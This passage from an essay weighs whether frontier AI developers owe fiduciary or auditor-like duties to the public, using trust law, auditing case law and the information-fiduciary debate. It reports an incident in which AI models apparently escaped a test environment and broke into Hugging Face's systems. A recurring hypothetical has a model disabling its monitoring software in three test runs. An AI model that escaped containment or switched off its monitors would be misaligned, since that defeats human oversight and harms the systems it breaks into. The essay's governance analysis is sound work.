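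Of the commitments by frontier developers discussed here, these come closest to trusteeship. If OpenAI's directors had to decide what to do about the three runs, they could not consider the revenue lost to a six-week delay. The same restriction made sense for the dam owner, who had to read the inspection report without considering the repair bill.

But the mission-only rule governs how directors decide and doesn't require them to tell anyone what they found. They could study the three runs fairly, repair the model and keep the result to themselves. The California agreement requires the corporation to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but doesn't specify that it must report findings about risk. It's also unclear what the rule covers. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* notes that "safety and security issues" include everything the nonprofit's safety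 committee does. In its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the group complained that OpenAI still hadn't publicly explained the category's limits.

Some evidence shows how the arrangement works in practice. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain contrasts this with an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The group could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems.

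This looks at least as much like a failure of care as of loyalty, because people can misjudge a warning sign without thinking about money. Outsiders would need to know what the staff weighed when they let the test continue. It is harder to be confident about that because nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board.

### Anthropic's balancing duty and its trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and has undertaken something different. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors considering the three runs may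 therefore give some weight to the cost of delay, whereas the uncle can't make a similar trade-off with the boy's money.

Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still let investors make a profit. The trust holds a special class of shares that carry no right to profits but let its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the directors.

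Despite its name, the trust doesn't make Anthropic a trustee for the public. The trustees hold shares and voting power, and their job is to help the company balance its goals. Lawyers call this a purpose trust because it serves an aim rather than a named person. The trustees' power is also limited, because Anthropic's founders will hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

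Anthropic's executives have sometimes used stronger words. In a 2026 announcement about the economist Ben Bernanke, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, described "a dual responsibility" to understand AI's economic effects and to act on them. That sounds like a duty of care, but she did not say to whom Anthropic owed it or that the company would put those people first. On Edelman's test, a reasonable listener would not conclude that Anthropic had accepted the role of trustee.

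### What Delaware law adds

Both corporations are registered in Delaware, whose law on public benefit corporations gives the public very little protection. Under section 365 of the General Corporation Law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the stated public benefit or because the company's conduct affects her. They owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing requirement, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

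Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company created the trust partly because the corporate form permits directors to balance public interests against profit but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Before OpenAI's restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* made the same point more bluntly, saying that a board in Delaware may choose profit over purpose.

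Edelman would not find this surprising. On the older view of company law that a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) describes, directors owe duties because they agreed to a role and received the powers that go with it. Company directors agreed to direct a company, so they owe their duties to the company. OpenAI's nonprofit directors instead agreed to run a charity whose purpose is to benefit the public. Delaware's government treats "all of humanity" as the beneficiary, represented by the state's attorney general. The clearest legal duty to the public in this field therefore comes from charity law and binds the board of one nonprofit.

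### Musk v. Altman

A lawsuit nearly tested whether OpenAI's early commitments had created a trust. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and donated to it in its first years, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI had breached it by building a business for private investors. OpenAI replied that no trust had existed. In May 2026 the court dismissed the claim because Musk had brought it too late, without deciding whether a trust had existed.

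Musk's claim was closer to the uncle's case than anything the public could bring, because he had handed over property and said he had given it for a stated purpose, whereas a hospital patient has handed over nothing. If Musk had won, the ruling would have concerned the money and what OpenAI built with it. Extending the trust to what the company knows about the risks of its models would have required a further argument.

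### The tobacco companies' Frank Statement

American courts have considered an industry's promise to the whole public before. In January 1954, soon after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, most of the large American tobacco companies ran *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate closely with public health authorities.

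Under Edelman's test, the cigarette companies' statement is at least as good a candidate for a fiduciary undertaking as OpenAI's sentence about humanity. The companies named a task, research, and declared that health came before profit. A reasonable smoker could have believed them.

Decades later, states and health insurers argued in court that the companies had assumed a special duty to the public and broken it. They relied on the rule that anyone who volunteers to protect others must use reasonable care. A neighbour who offers to watch a child in the swimming pool, for example, takes on this duty even though he could have refused. So the plaintiffs were claiming a duty of care, not a duty of loyalty.

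They had little success with it. In 1996 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the insurer Blue Cross could not sue on the special-duty theory, though it allowed the insurer's consumer-protection claims to continue. Several federal appeals courts later rejected lawsuits by union health funds because the funds' losses were too remote from the companies' conduct. These rulings depended largely on who was suing, so they leave open whether the statement created a duty to smokers themselves.

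The Frank Statement did more damage to the companies in a fraud case, *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006). Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for about fifty years, and she treated their 1954 promises as part of the scheme. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. She did not have to find that the companies were anyone's fiduciaries, because fraud law also applies to businesses that are not fiduciaries, such as car sellers.

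The tobacco cases therefore offer the public some protection against an AI developer that makes safety promises it knows are false. They offer much less against one that made its promises sincerely but later let a launch date influence how it read its test results, a problem that only a duty of loyalty addresses directly.

### A developer that promises nothing

The undertaking view gives developers a reason to avoid making commitments. A cautious lawyer would advise every developer to keep the word "fiduciary" out of its documents. OpenAI can be accused of disloyalty because of a sentence it wrote in 2018, while a rival can avoid the accusation by writing nothing. Yet a patient faces the same danger whichever company sold the hospital its software.

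Defenders can reply that the silent company still has to warn people of serious danger, take reasonable care and obey the law. Loyalty requires more, because people must set aside their own interests for someone else's. It seems fair to ask whether they agreed to that, as the uncle did when he took a job he could have turned down.

A legislature can still require an undertaking. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted in *Galambos* that one may arise from the exercise of statutory powers. Suppose a law allowed companies to release a frontier model only if they accepted a duty to assess its risks for the public's benefit. A developer that released a model under that law would have given the undertaking, much as the uncle did when he agreed to act under his sister's will.

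## The view that developers owe a public duty like an auditor's

American securities law already imposes a similar duty on accountants. A company that sells shares to the public must file financial statements checked by an independent accountant. The company pays the accountant, but she also takes on a responsibility to investors, who did not hire her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers. An auditor's duty goes well beyond the duty to warn about failing brakes, but it requires less loyalty than the uncle owes his nephew.

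Suppose a biscuit manufacturer hires an accountant to check its accounts, and she discovers that half the listed stock isn't in the warehouse. The manufacturer would rather she kept quiet. But the check exists largely for people like a retired teacher who is thinking of investing her savings in the company, even though they don't pay the accountant or know her name.

The accountant publishes an opinion on the company's accounts. An unqualified opinion means the accounts give a fair picture of the company. A qualified opinion means they do so except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they don't. If she couldn't find out enough to judge, she issues a disclaimer.

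### A tax dispute over $7,830

A well-known statement of the auditor's public duty comes from a tax case involving Arthur Young & Co., which audited the oil company Amerada Hess. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began a routine check of Amerada's tax returns and found $7,830 in questionable payments from a "special disbursement account". It opened a criminal investigation and ordered Arthur Young to hand over its files on the company. Amerada told the firm to refuse.

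The argument was mainly about an auditor's papers on a company's tax reserve, the money large companies set aside in case the tax authorities reject doubtful parts of their returns. To check that the reserve is big enough, the auditor asks managers which parts are doubtful and often works out what the company would owe if the authorities rejected them all. These papers show where a tax return is weakest, so Amerada had good reason to keep them from the IRS.

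A federal appeals court sided with Amerada on these papers. It feared that companies would stop being frank with auditors if the tax authorities could obtain the auditors' notes, and that investors would end up with worse accounts. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984).

The Court reasoned partly that Congress had given the IRS broad powers to demand documents and that only Congress should narrow them. It also rejected a comparison with lawyers, whose working papers get some protection because a lawyer's job is to put the client's case as favourably as possible. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an auditor who certifies a company's accounts takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" and owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and stockholders and to the investing public. He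 said this "public watchdog" function requires her to stay wholly independent of the client. If the law kept her papers secret, she would look like the company's advocate, and investors might stop believing her.

Burger answered the worry about frankness by arguing that an auditor who thinks managers are holding things back can't give an unqualified opinion, and that no responsible company would risk losing one. This assumes that auditors notice when managers hold things back, which they sometimes fail to do.

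### Certification and the legal monopoly

The accountant's public responsibility comes from certifying the accounts. Federal rules require an independent certified public accountant to audit a listed company's statements, so the biscuit manufacturer can't choose just anyone to do it. This gives licensed accountants a monopoly on a valuable service. It is reasonable to see the public duty as a condition of the monopoly, and an accountant who doesn't want to accept it can do other work. This makes her more like the uncle, who accepted a job on known terms, than the dam owner, who accepted no job.

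An auditor can't be loyal to any one investor as a fiduciary would be, although "ultimate allegiance" sounds like that kind of loyalty. Suppose the retired teacher wants to buy shares in the biscuit company and her neighbour wants to sell his. News of the missing stock would help the teacher and hurt the neighbour. The auditor can't promote both their interests, but she can tell them both the truth at the same time. She would betray her office if she warned the neighbour a week early so that he could sell.

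The uncle also had to be fair between his nephew and a cousin, but he managed money for each of them. The auditor manages no money for investors and has no authority to trade for them. She owes them independence, competent checking and an honest opinion, given publicly. Her duty is quasi-fiduciary because it includes a strict rule against conflicts of interest and a form of candour, but does not generally require her to advance anyone's interests. In the dam case, she would be the independent engineer, but would also have to tell the town what the report means.

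### Who can sue a careless auditor

The *Arthur Young* decision settled who could read some papers, but not whether an investor could sue a careless auditor, which courts have usually been reluctant to allow.

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche checked the books of Fred Stern & Co. and certified that the company was worth just over $1 million. According to Quimbee's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, Stern's officers had given the auditors false figures, and Touche knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors. Ultramares lent Stern money and couldn't recover it. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 against Touche.

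In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals rejected the negligence claim. He feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" (quoted in EBSCO's summary), under which one slip by a junior clerk could have bankrupted the firm. He left room for fraud claims, including cases where an auditor was so careless that she could not honestly have believed her certificate.

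Nine years earlier, however, Cardozo had let a buyer of beans recover from a public weigher hired by the seller. The weigher had overstated the weight, so the buyer paid for more beans than it got. The weigher was certifying one sale to one known buyer, whereas anybody might have relied on Stern's balance sheet.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached a similar result by asking what an audit is for. In *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then taken it over. It complained that the audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The Lords held that the law requires audits so that shareholders as a body can supervise the directors, not to help individuals pick shares. The auditors therefore owed Caparo no duty of care when it bought shares, even after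 it had become a shareholder.

Arthur Young returned to court in the California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). It had audited Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers that later went bankrupt, and investors who had lost money sued. Their expert found more than 40 deficiencies in one audit. He concluded that a reported operating profit of $69,000 was a loss of more than $3 million, and that the auditors had noticed serious weaknesses in the company's accounting controls without reporting them to management. The court nevertheless refused to make auditors liable to outsiders for ordinary negligence, and the California Court of Appeal confirmed this rule in *Industrial Indemnity Co. v. Touche Ross & Co* (1993). Investors could still sue for fraud, and some could sue if the auditor had specifically intended them to rely on the report.

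One of the *Bily* court's reasons was that the client "retains effective primary control of the financial reporting process", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Harm*. Another was that lenders and investors can protect themselves, for example by commissioning their own checks. The first reason applies strongly to AI evaluators, who mostly see what a developer lets them see. The second doesn't apply to the hospital patient, who can't commission a check on a model she has never heard of. She might also be physically injured rather than lose money on shares, and courts are generally more willing to let people sue over injuries.

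An auditor can have a public responsibility that most of the public can't enforce in court. Regulators can still punish her, and her profession can take away her licence. People who want AI companies to owe this kind of duty should say who would enforce it, because the accounting cases suggest it wouldn't usually be the person harmed.

### When the company won't act

American law also tells an auditor what to do if she finds that her client may have broken the law. Congress added the rule to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, as section 10A. It works in stages:

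1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably happened and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, she tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, and senior managers don't put things right, she reports to the full board. This stage applies only if their failure is serious enough to change her opinion on the accounts or make her resign.
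3. The board then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and to send her a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, she must give the SEC her own report by the end of the next business day, even if she resigns.

The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what she puts in that report. She doesn't have to tell the press, and investors may hear nothing for months, but the directors can't keep a serious finding between themselves and her, even if they believe silence would be better for the shareholders.

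In the three-runs case, an equivalent rule would give the managers and then the board a chance to deal with the model before anyone told a regulator. The trigger would have to be something like danger instead of illegality, because a model that switches off its monitoring software in a test hasn't broken any law. Danger is much harder to define than illegality. Accountants have had decades to argue about how large an error must be before it is material, whereas Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has agreed how much an AI system must change before an auditor should look at it again.

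### The developer is the company under audit

The main difficulty with the analogy is that a developer is in the position of the biscuit manufacturer, not the auditor. The developer made the product, keeps the records, and has the most to lose from a bad report. A manufacturer is expected to keep honest books and show them to the auditor, but nobody expects it to be a public watchdog over itself.

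A defender can reply that developers already do part of the auditor's job. They test their own models, judge whether the results are acceptable, and publish safety reports that customers rely on. If certifying accounts creates a public responsibility, certifying a model should too. But Burger tied that responsibility to total independence from the client, and a developer can never be independent of itself. If self-certification is the problem, the natural remedy is to have somebody else certify the model, because calling the developer its own watchdog would not remove the conflict of interest.

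That makes outside evaluators better candidates. Some already have a little of the auditor's role, such as METR, a nonprofit that investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. But an evaluator who works through a company's own interface usually has to send it the test questions in readable form, and the company could then prepare its model for them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in August 2026 in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see. The trial left some things unverified and still relied partly on Google. An accountant with this little access to a company's books might well have to decline to give an opinion on them.

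A company's own safety staff know far more than outside assessors do. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety processes, not a replacement for them. Large companies in other industries often employ internal auditors, who check the work of other departments and report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that frontier developers do the same, with a chief audit executive in charge and outside specialists brought in where needed. It favours auditing a company's systems and governance as well as its models, because a model test can miss a failure in how the company is run.

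Internal auditors are well placed to examine the three runs, since they could see the logs, interview the engineers and ask why the launch date hadn't moved. But the company employs them, and Brundage and colleagues think an internal audit team isn't independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. The accounting profession also separates the two roles, with internal auditors reporting problems to the directors and outside auditors reporting them to people outside the company.

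### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should then assess them too. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

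On 3 December the companies each agreed to form an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

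A competent auditor under the accord would want to see three runs in which a model switched off its monitoring, because they are evidence about whether a control works. But her report would go to the board committee. Mascellino's account and the reported deadlines include no promise to publish it or send it to a regulator, and no ban on publishing it, so what the public learns may depend on each company's contract with its auditor.

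In *Caparo*, the auditor's duty depended on whom the audit was meant to serve, and on the reported terms the developer's audit serves the directors. The public would benefit if the directors acted on what they read, much as it benefits when a factory hires a good safety consultant. But the hospital couldn't read the auditor's opinion before it bought the model.

The accord also lacks the legal backing that accountants have. President Trump told reporters it was morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise would not lose the right to release a model, whereas a listed company that doesn't file audited accounts is breaking the law. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

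### What an AI auditor would owe the public

Brundage and colleagues would give the public more than the accord does. They want auditors to see non-public information, such as training processes, decision records and staff interviews, and to judge a company's practices as a whole.

| | Auditor of a US listed company | Auditor under the accord, as reported | Auditor in Brundage and colleagues' proposal |
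|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor checks | Financial statements | Whether safety controls work | Safety and security claims and practices |
| Why the company agrees | Securities law | Voluntary pledge | Pressure from customers, insurers and investors, and later perhaps law |
| What the public sees | The auditor's opinion | No publication promised | A summary of scope, level of assurance and conclusions |
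| Who checks the auditor | A public oversight board | No one named | A similar board for AI |

The full report would go to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. The company could publish a summary, but the auditor would have to attest that it was fair. An arbitrator could settle disagreements about what to leave out. This arrangement is close to the accountant's duty of candour, and it gives outsiders a conclusion they can use without giving criminals the details of a security weakness.

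Readers would also learn how much to trust the conclusion. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, its auditors should draw a negative conclusion.

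In the three-runs case, the public summary might amount to a qualified opinion that the company's controls work, except that in a few tests the model disabled its monitoring. The hospital could then ask the developer about those tests or keep its own logs. It would still rely on the auditor's judgment of whether the tests were realistic, but the auditor wouldn't be trying to meet a launch date.

An auditor might have a client to protect. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the American campaign group POGO, says auditors have a fundamental conflict of interest because they are supposed to serve the public but are paid by the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the result, bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company, and make people wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. They admit that an auditor may still hope for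 next year's contract, and wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor.

They would also have governments create a body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. An AI version would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Such a body could enforce a public duty even if no patient could sue.

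Liability is a harder problem, because an auditor whose fee is small compared with the developer's revenue might refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear that the company would sue her over an honest but damaging report. Brundage and colleagues therefore want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, provided that it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability when somebody is harmed. Protecting auditors from the company's lawsuits seems easy to justify, since section 10A already gives accountants something similar. It would be much harder to justify protecting them from an injured patient's lawsuit, because their whole claim to a public role is that people like the patient can rely on them.

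## The sceptical view: fiduciary language is the wrong tool

Sceptics would protect the public from AI developers with specific rules, inspectors and lawsuits. They think talk of trusteeship adds little and may make such rules harder to get. Auditing already works this way. An accountant who finds that half a manufacturer's stock is missing has duties under section 10A, a licence she could lose, and an oversight board that checks her work, and none of these requires anybody to call her a fiduciary. American lawyers have already had much of the argument over fiduciary language in debates about social media companies.

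### Balkin's information fiduciaries

A doctor who learns that a patient drinks heavily may not sell that fact to an insurer. A stranger who overheard it in a bar might have a constitutional right to repeat it, but the doctor doesn't, because of her relationship with the patient. The legal scholar Jack Balkin used this contrast in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) to argue that the law should treat some online companies like doctors, lawyers and accountants, whom he called "information fiduciaries". Google or Facebook would then have to avoid using people's data against them, even if their terms of service made no such promise.

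He thought the duties should depend on the service and on how much trust and dependence it created, so a search engine would not owe exactly the same duties as a psychotherapist. A company that relied on trade secrets might owe less candour. He also took up a suggestion by the internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain that companies might volunteer for fiduciary status in return for tax incentives or legal immunities.

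The idea spread quickly. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on it. Pozen (2019) noted in *Balkanization on Balkinization* that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had "sounded supportive notes".

Balkin's information fiduciary proposal gives less support to public trusteeship over AI risk than its name suggests. The main duty it gives companies is not to misuse the information they hold about their users, whereas a frontier developer's main duty would be to reveal the information it holds about its own model.

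In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016), Balkin argued that people who operate robots, algorithms and AI agents are fiduciaries towards their end users, clients and customers, but owe the general public only a duty not to become an "algorithmic nuisance". By this he meant using superior information and computing power to shift the costs of a business onto other people. He compared such cost-shifting to pollution, and a review on Jotwell explains that he wanted companies to bear those costs themselves. On this scheme the hospital patient is like someone living beside a factory, which must not poison her but doesn't have to be loyal to her.

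### Two sets of duties

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the best-known attack on Balkin's proposal, Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted that the concept was an adequate response even to the problems Balkin stressed. Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency.

Their main example was Facebook. Its directors owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, who profit when users find the site addictive and argue with each other on it. If Facebook also owed loyalty to its users, it would have to make the site less addictive and protect their privacy better, and its directors would seem to be under two conflicting duties. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, sets out the four solutions that Khan and Pozen considered:

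1. The directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen thought that Delaware law forbids this.
2. They could treat users well because it pays in the long run. Khan and Pozen answered that Facebook's board evidently didn't believe it would pay, or the company would have done it already.
3. Legislators could rewrite corporate law to put users ahead of shareholders. Balkin had not asked for that.
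4. The duty to users could give way whenever it seriously threatened the company's value. But then, they wrote, "it is unclear what work the concept is supposed to be doing".

Tuch, a corporate law scholar, replies that Balkin's critics confused companies with their directors. Delaware law imposes fiduciary duties on the people who run a corporation, whereas Balkin would impose them on the corporation. Both sets of duties commonly coexist in finance. The asset manager BlackRock, a Delaware corporation, owes fiduciary duties to its customers, while its directors owe duties to its shareholders.

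Directors must also keep their company within the law, even when breaking it would be more profitable. If a statute made Facebook a fiduciary for its users, its directors' own duties would require them to make it comply. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) make a similar point about the minimum wage, which also costs shareholders money without putting directors in an impossible position.

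Courts also rarely punish directors for being too generous to outsiders. Under the American business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted honestly, on an informed basis and for the company's good. Tuch cites the legal scholar Jonathan Macey's view that, outside takeovers, only one court has ever faulted directors for failing to maximise profits. It did so in a 1919 case about the Ford Motor Company, after Henry Ford had more or less told the court that his company made too much money.

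Tuch's reply works for a legal duty but less well for a moral one, because corporate law doesn't require directors to obey moral duties as it requires them to obey statutes. A board that postponed a launch to investigate the three runs could say that a scandal would hurt the company later, and a court would almost certainly accept this. But a court would probably also accept a decision to launch on schedule. Corporate law therefore allows directors to act somewhat like trustees for the public but doesn't require it. OpenAI's directors are an exception on safety decisions because of the agreements with Delaware and California.

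### A duty nobody can define or enforce

Doctors give each patient individual expert judgement, and the patient understands and approves the basic terms. In *Symposium*, a law-blog introduction to their argument, Khan and Pozen said that Facebook mainly gives people access to a network, and that surveys suggested over two-thirds of its users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests. A frontier developer is more like a doctor in one respect, because deciding whether three strange test results matter takes expertise. But the hospital patient has approved even less than a Facebook user, who at least opened an account.

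It is also hard to say what loyalty requires. According to a Politico article that the trade association CDIA quoted, Khan and Pozen compared abuse of user data to pollution and wanted "clear prohibitions and economic disincentives" instead of "morally laden standards". Knowing whether a company has obeyed a rule to report within three days is much easier than knowing whether it has been loyal.

Richards and Hartzog reply that negligence is just as vague, and that its vagueness has allowed judges to apply it to cars and later machines. They add that a company unsure exactly what the law forbids may act more cautiously. Vague duties also become more definite over time. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives the example of trustees' investments. An American court decided in 1830 that a trustee should invest as a prudent man would. Lawyers later tied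 the standard to modern portfolio theory, and many states adopted the result, so the uncle can now find fairly detailed guidance on investing £200,000.

This is a good answer for investments and consumer privacy, where judges see many disputes, but a worse one for serious AI accidents, which will be rare if things go well. Courts could take decades to work out what loyalty requires of a developer with three bad test results, and a case might reach them only after a serious accident.

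In *The Punctilio of Humanity*, an article about OpenAI's Charter, Latsonas (2026) thinks that the breadth of a duty to humanity is a problem, and uses the New York case *Meinhard v. Salmon* for comparison. Two men had invested together in leasing a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a better deal, which he took without telling his partner. The court held that he should have disclosed it. Salmon had one partner and one offer to tell him about, so a judge could easily say what he had done wrong. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty owed to everyone could bind a company in this way.

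Someone must also be able to enforce the duty. During the 2019 debate, Harold Feld pointed out in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary. He valued Balkin's framework as a model for legislation instead. Tuch's evidence that directors rarely lose in court also gives reason to doubt that fiduciary duties would control AI companies. Shareholders have money, lawyers and clear legal rights, yet they almost never win by arguing that directors should have pursued profit harder. They do better against directors who make deals with themselves, because those deals leave records that a judge can review. A decision to treat three test results as unimportant looks much more like a business judgement than self-dealing.

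Richards and Hartzog think a duty of loyalty would help people sue in American federal courts, where plaintiffs must show a concrete injury similar to one that courts have traditionally recognised. Many privacy claims fail because the victim can't point to any loss. Courts have treated disloyalty as a wrong for hundreds of years, so a breach would count as an injury even if nobody lost money. That would help users whom a company had invited to trust it, but it wouldn't obviously help patients who have never heard of the company, so a statute would have to specify who may act for those patients.

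### A flattering label

Khan and Pozen's most political objection was that the fiduciary idea could stop legislators from doing more. They feared it would encourage an "enervating complacency" about platforms' power. In their view, Facebook's business model and market dominance caused many of the harms, and a fiduciary duty would leave both in place. The company could give up a few blatant abuses and then call itself trustworthy. Zuckerberg was friendly towards the proposal, which is mild evidence for this worry.

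AI companies can already use flattering labels. Latsonas argues that public benefit corporations can benefit from the form's good reputation while still putting shareholders first, since Delaware's courts haven't defined how directors should balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, told him that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely". Zittrain's incentives would be especially risky, because if Congress gave a developer immunity from lawsuits for calling itself humanity's fiduciary, an injured patient could have fewer rights than she has now.

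Balkin proposed the fiduciary model as a supplement to other laws. His 2020 paper *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* also calls for competition reform and would require companies to let regulators inspect their algorithms. Richards and Hartzog call the choice between loyalty and competition law a false one, writing that "[e]ven loyal companies might need to be broken up."

Both sides are predicting how politicians will behave, and there is little evidence to test the predictions. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* (Serwin, Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States is still the only advanced economy without a comprehensive national data protection law. Congress can hardly have neglected stronger rules because it was satisfied with a fiduciary one. The objection is still a sensible warning against regulating a company less because of how it describes itself.

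### Easterbrook and Fischel on contracts

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two scholars of law and economics, challenged the idea that fiduciary duties have any special moral character. A woman who hires a financial adviser can't write instructions for every movement of the market or watch every trade. In their view, as Benthall and Shekman explain it, the law fills the gaps with the terms she and the adviser would have agreed to if negotiating had cost nothing, which are loyalty and care. The adviser gives up some chances to profit and charges more for it, and a court can decide later whether the client got the loyalty and care she paid for.

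Their theory supports candour towards a developer's customers. If the hospital had thought to ask, it would surely have wanted a clause requiring the developer to report any test in which the model disabled its monitoring. A court could reasonably treat this as a missing term. But the patient has no contract with the developer, so there are no gaps to fill. Asking what everyone exposed to AI would have agreed with all the companies that build it would be a way of designing laws for strangers, which legislatures and the law of negligence already do.

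One objection to the contract view is that a disloyal trustee may have to give up her profit, whereas a person who breaks an ordinary contract usually pays only for the loss. Easterbrook and Fischel's supporters can answer that the parties would have wanted a harsher penalty, since disloyalty is hard to catch. Lange leaves the dispute open and insists only that the duties go beyond the terms people actually agreed to. The dispute matters little for AI risk, because even if fiduciary duties have an independent moral basis, somebody still has to show that this basis covers strangers.

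### A claim to decide for humanity

Calling a company humanity's trustee might give it more power instead of less, because a trustee can sometimes override the wishes of the people it serves. Richards and Hartzog distinguish loyalty to a person's instructions from loyalty to his best interests. A lawyer must usually follow her client's instructions, even when she thinks he is making a mistake. But the trustee of a teenage orphan may refuse to buy him a sports car and instead spend the money on his education. When a person is especially vulnerable or his instructions are hard to discern, loyalty means serving his best interests rather than obeying him.

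Humanity can't instruct a company, so a developer that took its trusteeship seriously would have to work out for itself what was good for eight billion people, and might feel entitled to overrule what many of them said they wanted. Most of them are adults, and many elect governments to make such decisions. Critics such as the legal scholar Seth Davis dispute even the claim that a government is its citizens' fiduciary, and voters can at least remove a government.

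In the three-runs case, the managers might sincerely believe that their model will speed up medical research and that the news would frighten politicians into banning it. They could then keep the result secret with a clear conscience, believing they were acting for humanity, whereas a car seller who hides a fault knows he is serving himself. Latsonas quotes a 2017 interview in which Sam Altman said that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". Humanity can't meet or dismiss a chief executive, so a company accountable only to humanity is in practice accountable to nobody.

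Defenders can reply that a fiduciary duty limits a power and doesn't create one. The managers will decide whether to launch even if nobody calls them fiduciaries, and it is better if they decide without thinking about revenue. Richards and Hartzog's duty is also limited, because companies would have to serve people's best interests only to the extent that those people had exposed themselves to the company. A duty of candour answers the objection better, because people who know about the three runs can make more of the decision themselves.

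The reply works for a duty to assess and report risks honestly, but much less well for a duty to run the company for humanity's good, because the directors would decide what that good is. Even the narrower duty needs an outside check. Managers may have a real safety reason to withhold some details, such as instructions for exploiting a weakness, and could use the same reason to withhold anything embarrassing.

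### Whether ordinary law is enough

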